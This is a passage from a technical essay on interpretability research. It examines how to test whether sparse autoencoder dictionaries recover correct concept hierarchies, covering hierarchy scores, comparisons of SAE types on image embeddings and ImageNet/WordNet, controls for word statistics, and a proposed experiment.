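All four models use hyperbolic space only at the output of a Euclidean network. Models like HELM, which also combine hidden states in hyperbolic space, could depend on curvature much more. Alvarado suggests replacing one hyperbolic operation at a time with its Euclidean counterpart, first in the trained model and then with retraining. If the model's outputs stayed the same, a linear dictionary would lose little by ignoring that operation.

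## How to test whether a dictionary recovered the right concept tree

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by its reconstruction error and its number of active latents. Neither measure depends on how the latents are linked into a tree, unless the dictionary uses those links to encode or decode. If a researcher adds links after training and puts "dog" under "vehicle", every reconstruction stays the same. If the dictionary instead has a gate that lets a latent fire only when its parent does, the same mistake would raise the error, because "dog" could fire only on vehicles. Sparsity can even favor the wrong tree, because replacing separate "animal" and "dog" latents with a merged one reduces the number of active latents.

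Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the concepts are right either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more frequent than others, all four SAE types they trained explained about 71% of the variance. A TopK SAE recovered 43% of the directions, but the other three types recovered only 7–9%, and nearly all the directions they recovered were among the most frequent. A child concept can't occur more often than its parent, so a dictionary that recovers mainly frequent directions could reconstruct well while missing most of the lower levels of a tree.

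A dictionary with better reconstruction can also recover concepts less accurately. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared five SAE types on a larger artificial dataset that includes hierarchies. The MP-SAE had the best reconstruction but recovered the true features poorly. Representing the same features in fewer dimensions improved its reconstruction further but made its recovery worse.

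### Requirements for a hierarchy

Grandien and colleagues propose a set of scores that measure the hierarchy itself and don't need a known tree. They start with how specific each latent is. For this they use the average similarity between the images that activate it, with more weight on the images that activate it strongly:

s = Σ a_i a_j sim(i, j) / Σ a_i a_j

Here a_i is the latent's activation on image i, rescaled from 0 to 1, and sim is the cosine similarity between two image embeddings. A latent for poodles should score higher than a latent for animals, because pictures of poodles are more alike than pictures of animals in general.

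The table gives the other six scores for a parent p and a child c.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Abstractness | 1 if s_p < s_c, otherwise 0 |
| Sibling similarity | Average cosine between the typical images of p's children |
| Activation implication | P(a_p > 0, given a_c > 0) |
| Activation dominance | P(a_p ≥ a_c, given that both are active) |
| Refinement frequency | P(at least one child of p is active, given a_p > 0) |
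| Conditional correlation | Rank correlation between a_p and the largest activation among p's children, on inputs where at least one child is active |

A child's "typical image" is the weighted average embedding of the 20 images that activate it most.

Suppose three latents have these activations on five images:

| Image | "Animal" | "Dog" | "Cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
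| 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

"Dog" is active on four images and "animal" is active on three of those, so activation implication is 0.75 for this pair. "Animal" is at least as strong as "dog" on two of those three images, so activation dominance is 0.67. The conditional correlation is −1 because "animal" gets weaker each time the activation of the strongest child increases.

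Image 5 is an ordinary case of absorption. Without it, activation implication would rise to 1, but the conditional correlation would still be −1. Grandien and colleagues call this pattern soft absorption, in which the parent still fires, but more weakly as the child fires more strongly.

Activation dominance and conditional correlation can both be low for a faithful dictionary. In Park and colleagues' geometry, "dog" is "animal" plus a refinement, and the refinement can be longer than the parent. If every dog had "animal" at strength 1 and the refinement at strength 2, dominance would be 0 even though the code was correct. If the two strengths varied independently, the expected correlation would be 0. A low score therefore shows soft absorption only if the true strengths of parent and child rise together, and researchers can check this only in data with known features.

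A test of the links between concepts has to compare each child with its own parent. Abstractness scores would barely change if the children of "dog" and "vehicle" were swapped, because both parents would still be broader than their new children. Sibling similarity would also miss a complete swap, since the poodles and terriers would stay together under "vehicle".

### Six SAEs on images

Grandien and colleagues trained six types of SAE on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings of captioned web images, and on image-patch activations inside the language model Gemma-4 E2B. The six were the TopK SAE, the H-SAE, the MP-SAE, the EWG-SAE and two Matryoshka designs. One Matryoshka design nests dictionaries of increasing size, as Bussmann and colleagues' does, and the other nests limits on how many latents can be active. The EWG-SAE sorts latents into groups with different sparsity weights.

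Only the H-SAE has built-in links between parents and children. For the others, a parent was linked to a child if the parent was active in at least 90% of the child's activations, weighted by strength. Small groups, latents with very many children, and links already implied by a longer chain were then removed.

The table shows the results on CLIP, averaged over three training runs. Each SAE had about 6,140 latents and 64 of them active.

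| SAE | Variance not explained | Latents in the graph | Latents at the third level or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.0% | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 13.6% | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 10.7% | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested limits | 11.2% | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 11.5% | 6,137 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | 6.1% | 0 | 0 |

Four of the SAEs have almost the same reconstruction error but very different graphs, and the SAE with by far the lowest error has no graph. Most of the hierarchies have only two levels.

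The Matryoshka SAE with nested limits is the exception, but some of its depth may come from latents that largely repeat each other. About 1,700 of its latents have a sibling that fires with them on more than half of the images where either fires. Sibling similarity can't detect this problem, because exact duplicates would get a perfect score. The graph does contain sensible families. A latent for birds has one for chickens below it, which has latents for roosters, hens and eggs below it. However, an egg isn't a kind of chicken. Another parent covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, probably because CLIP learned from captions that use the word "pool" for several of them.

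The H-SAE's parents and children fire together consistently because its gate forces them to. But the images that activate a given latent are, on average, about as similar to each other as random images, and parents are usually more specific than their children. In one family, the parent responds to kitchens and living rooms, and the children have no clear connection to it. Muchane and colleagues found much more coherent families in text, so the failure may depend on the data or the settings. Their subspaces had four or eight dimensions, for example, compared with 16 here.

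Soft absorption, in which a parent weakens as its children grow stronger, appeared in many families in every SAE with a graph, even though the average conditional correlation was above zero. The Matryoshka designs reduced ordinary absorption but did not fix soft absorption. The main patterns were similar for all three image encoders, which suggests that they come from how the SAEs are trained rather than from one encoder's geometry.

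All of these data are visual, including the activations from Gemma, which received images without any text. The results may not apply to the concepts a model uses to process text.

The method of building the graphs also favors latents that fire together. It guarantees a high activation implication for every link it accepts, and it can miss a hierarchy that an SAE stores in another way. The MP-SAE's graph was probably empty because its selection procedure makes similar latents less likely to fire together. When Grandien and colleagues used a different measure of shared activation, the MP-SAE produced a graph of about 500 latents. The child was more specific than the parent in only 3% of the links, and the parent was active in only 12% of the child's activations. Activation dominance was still 0.94, so a high activation dominance means little unless the other scores are also good.

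In text, too, two features firing together is weak evidence that one concept is a kind of the other. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) examined more than 4,000 links in which one feature's activity appeared to contain another's. In over 95% of them, the two features shared fewer than half of their top eight activating tokens, and the paper classifies these links as predictive rather than taxonomic. But this criterion is strict, and it could reject a correct link between "animal" and "dog" if the top tokens for "animal" were all general words such as "creature" rather than dog breeds.

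### Comparing latents with WordNet and ImageNet

A known hierarchy gives a more direct test. ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, takes its 1,000 standard classes from WordNet, so each class has a chain of more general concepts above it. Grandien and colleagues used this hierarchy to check two of their scores, treating each class as a latent active on its own images. The child was more specific than the parent in 94% of links, and the average sibling similarity was 0.86. So a correct hierarchy scores well, but the check doesn't show that an incorrect one scores badly.

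Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs from each of DINOv2's 40 layers against the same hierarchy. For each latent, they took the set of classes that activate it and found the smallest WordNet concept that includes them all. They then calculated

coverage = classes that activate the latent / classes under that concept

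At layer 24, one latent responded to seven bird species and had a coverage of 0.119, which means that ImageNet has 59 classes of birds. At layer 36, 90 latents that responded to several classes had a coverage of exactly 1. They matched groups such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. (The paper's discussion credits early layers with the stronger match, but its results show the opposite.)

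Olson and colleagues don't report how many matches chance would produce, but we can estimate a rough limit. If each of the 12,288 latents responded to two random classes, chance would produce at most about 12 perfect latents, far fewer than 90. This is because complete groups of two in a tree can't overlap, so at most 500 of the 499,500 possible pairs can be complete groups. This rules out random grouping, but the latents could still be grouping classes by appearance. For example, a model could group whales together because they look alike, without having any concept of a whale.

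Coverage is also sensitive to single mistakes. If a latent responded to all 59 birds and one airliner, the smallest concept covering them would include nearly all of ImageNet, and coverage would fall from 1 to about 0.06. Because coverage evaluates one latent at a time, it would not show whether a dictionary with perfect latents for "whale" and "mammal" had linked them.

### Scores for the links

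Research on embeddings offers three ways to score the links themselves. The first is mean average precision, which Nickel and Kiela used for WordNet. For each concept, the researcher uses the dictionary to rank all possible parents, then calculates the precision at each true parent's position. Suppose "lapdog" has the parents "dog" and "pet", and the ranking puts "dog" first, "animal" second and "pet" third. The precision is 1/1 at "dog" and 2/3 at "pet", so the average precision is 0.83. The final score is the mean of the average precisions for all concepts.

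The ranking should use a directional measure, such as activation implication, because a symmetric one, such as cosine similarity, could rank a concept's children among its parents. Ranking "animal" as a parent of "lapdog" is an error if only direct parents count, but not if all ancestors do, so a researcher should report a score for each. Ranking also doesn't reveal links that shouldn't exist, because every concept gets a ranking even if it has no parent. A researcher should therefore also report the F1 of the links that the dictionary predicts. If a tree has 84 links and a dictionary predicts 100, of which 63 are correct, its precision is 0.63, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.68.

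Cophenetic correlation comes from research on clustering, and compares the tree as a whole with a separate measure of similarity. Grandien and colleagues adapted it by correlating the depth of two latents' lowest common ancestor with the similarity of the latents' typical images. "Dog" and "cat" should be more similar than "dog" and "owl", because "mammal", the lowest common ancestor of the first pair, is deeper in the tree than "animal", that of the second. On CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.02 for the EWG-SAE to 0.25 for the Matryoshka SAE with nested limits. In a graph with two levels, this score measures little more than whether similar latents share a parent.

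The third option is to hide some links and test whether the method predicts them. An ordinary SAE is not trained on links, but a researcher who uses WordNet to name the latents or set the threshold for a link can still tune those choices to the links being tested. It is safer to make these choices on some branches, such as tools and foods, and test on others, such as animals. The hidden links should also be direct, since chaining the visible links recovers most indirect ones.

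### What word statistics can reproduce

Nava and Wyart found that co-occurrence in text follows distance in WordNet, so a dictionary that had learned only which words share contexts could do well on many of these tests. The table shows where this risk is greatest and which comparison would detect it.

| Score | Could word statistics produce it? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling similarity, cophenetic correlation | Yes, related words share contexts | The same score for vectors built from co-occurrence alone |
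| Abstractness, direction of links | Largely, general words tend to be more frequent | Labels shuffled among equally frequent concepts |
| Activation implication, refinement frequency | Yes, if the parent is active often enough | Random graphs with the same firing rates and family sizes |
| Average precision, hidden links | Partly, for the same reasons | Co-occurrence vectors and shuffled labels |
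| Effects of edits | Not without access to the network | Random dictionaries and random directions |

Shuffling the labels changes which concept each latent stands for but keeps the graph, so any score that remains comes from the graph's shape or from frequency. A random-graph control keeps the latents and rewires the links between them.

Comparison with random graphs matters most when a method always returns a tree. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) built "feature families" for embeddings of scientific abstracts. They kept the strongest co-activations that formed a tree, then pointed each link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one. Almost any data would yield families this way, and frequency alone determines which latent is the parent. To check the families, they compared how often parents fired with their children to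 how often the children fired with one another. The median ratio of the first to the second was 11 in their smallest astronomy SAE but 1.2 in their largest computer science SAE, where siblings fired together almost as often as parents and children. They suggested using an existing astronomy thesaurus as an outside standard.

Tests with edits also need controls, because a successful edit isn't good evidence for a dictionary unless a mostly random one fails at the same edit. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose atoms or encoder rows stayed at random values, or whose atoms could move only a limited distance from a random start. These baselines scored 0.73 on edits to facts, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs, and nearly matched them on the interpretability of latents (0.87 against 0.90). The baselines with movable atoms aren't purely random, since an atom that must keep a cosine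 of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept's true direction.

The dictionaries also need to have the same number of parameters and active latents, and to be trained on the same number of examples. A box needs two parameters per dimension and an atom only one, so boxes have an advantage when both have the same number of dimensions. In the comparison on CLIP, the H-SAE had about 9.6 million parameters and the TopK SAE about 9.4 million, by the formulas for the two designs, so a smaller parameter count doesn't explain the H-SAE's poor hierarchy.

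Finally, the scores themselves need testing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran several standard tests on a perfect dictionary, made from the true features of artificial data. On one test, which measures whether removing latents can correct a biased classifier, the perfect dictionary ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Scores can also be noisy. On one score for edits to facts, a difference between two single measurements is reliable only if it is at least about 0.075. When Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs on that score, a different one scored highest in each of three training runs.

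### An experiment to separate the four views

No published experiment compares all four views under these conditions. Such an experiment would start with artificial activations, where the tree is known, and then move to a language model.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's dataset is a good base for the first stage. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of them form 128 trees with four children per parent and three levels below the root. A child can be active only if its parent is, two siblings are never active together, and a child's strength rises with its parent's, so conditional correlation is a fair score here. But every feature is a linear direction, which favors the two views that keep linear atoms. The trees are also shallow, and no feature has two parents.

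The experiment would therefore need several versions of the data:

- linear features in deeper trees, with some features that have two parents
- concepts that combine by addition inside hyperbolic space, with the result mapped back to activation space
- concepts that are nested regions, with each activation drawn from the overlap of the regions that apply
- linear features with the same frequencies but no hierarchy

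The last version would show how many false links each method produces. The researchers would train every dictionary on every version, with enough latents for all the features, and repeat each run at least five times. A second set of runs with fewer latents would show how each design performs when it can't represent every feature. They would also score the perfect dictionary and discard any metric that ranks it below a trained one.

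The test would compare an ordinary SAE with links added afterwards, a gated or linked SAE, a hyperbolic SAE that adds its atoms inside the ball, and a dictionary of boxes with a decoder. The hyperbolic SAE would need a Euclidean control with the same hierarchy losses, because those losses could otherwise explain any advantage. For the same reason, the ordinary SAE would need a version whose penalty doesn't count active ancestors.

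Three scores would matter most. Link recovery is the F1 of the asserted links, after matching each latent to the true feature whose activity it follows best. This matching also works for boxes, which have no direction to compare. Absorption is the share of a parent's true occurrences on which its latent does not fire but a child's latent does. The edit score measures how far the reconstruction, after one concept is removed from the code, is from the activation that the data generator produces without that concept.

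The second stage would use Gemma-2-2B, so its results could be compared with many of the earlier ones. The known hierarchies would be WordNet nouns, with all their parents, and the places that Sakata and colleagues used. The researchers would name the latents and set all thresholds using some branches, then score the links on the rest.

An edit test would replace "dog" with "cat" in the code and leave "animal" alone. The model's answers about barking should then change, but its answers about whether the creature breathes should not. If 80% of the answers that should change did, and 15% of the others also changed, the score would be 80 − 15 = 65 points. The test would compare each edit with a random change of the same size, an edit using a mostly random dictionary, and an edit along a direction from a simple linear classifier.

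Each view predicts a different pattern:

| View | Link recovery | Absorption | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear dictionaries are enough | Links added afterwards match built-in ones | Disappears once ancestors are free | Adding and subtracting atoms works best |
| The tree belongs in the structure | Built-in links win on hidden branches and rarely appear in data without a tree | Lowest with gates or links, even when ancestors are free elsewhere | Editing a parent carries over to its children |
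| Hierarchy calls for hyperbolic space | The hyperbolic SAE beats its Euclidean twin, most clearly on deep trees | Lower than in the twin | Addition inside the ball predicts effects better than ordinary sums |
| Concepts are regions | Boxes win where concepts have several parents or exclude each other | Lowest where training enforces containment | Moving an activation into a region works better than adding an atom |

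On the artificial data, each dictionary should do best on the version that matches its own assumptions. If one doesn't, its training is at fault, and a failure on Gemma would be little evidence against those assumptions. If they all do, the results on Gemma would show which assumptions fit a real network.

The comparison between the hyperbolic SAE and its twin should also vary the number of dimensions, because low distortion is mainly an advantage when there are few. If the hyperbolic SAE did better in ten dimensions but tied at the full 2,304, hyperbolic space would be useful for compact maps of concepts, but there would be no case for using it in the decoder.

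Boxes might also recover the most links while ordinary sums best predict the effects of edits. A researcher could then keep a linear decoder and use boxes to organize its latents.
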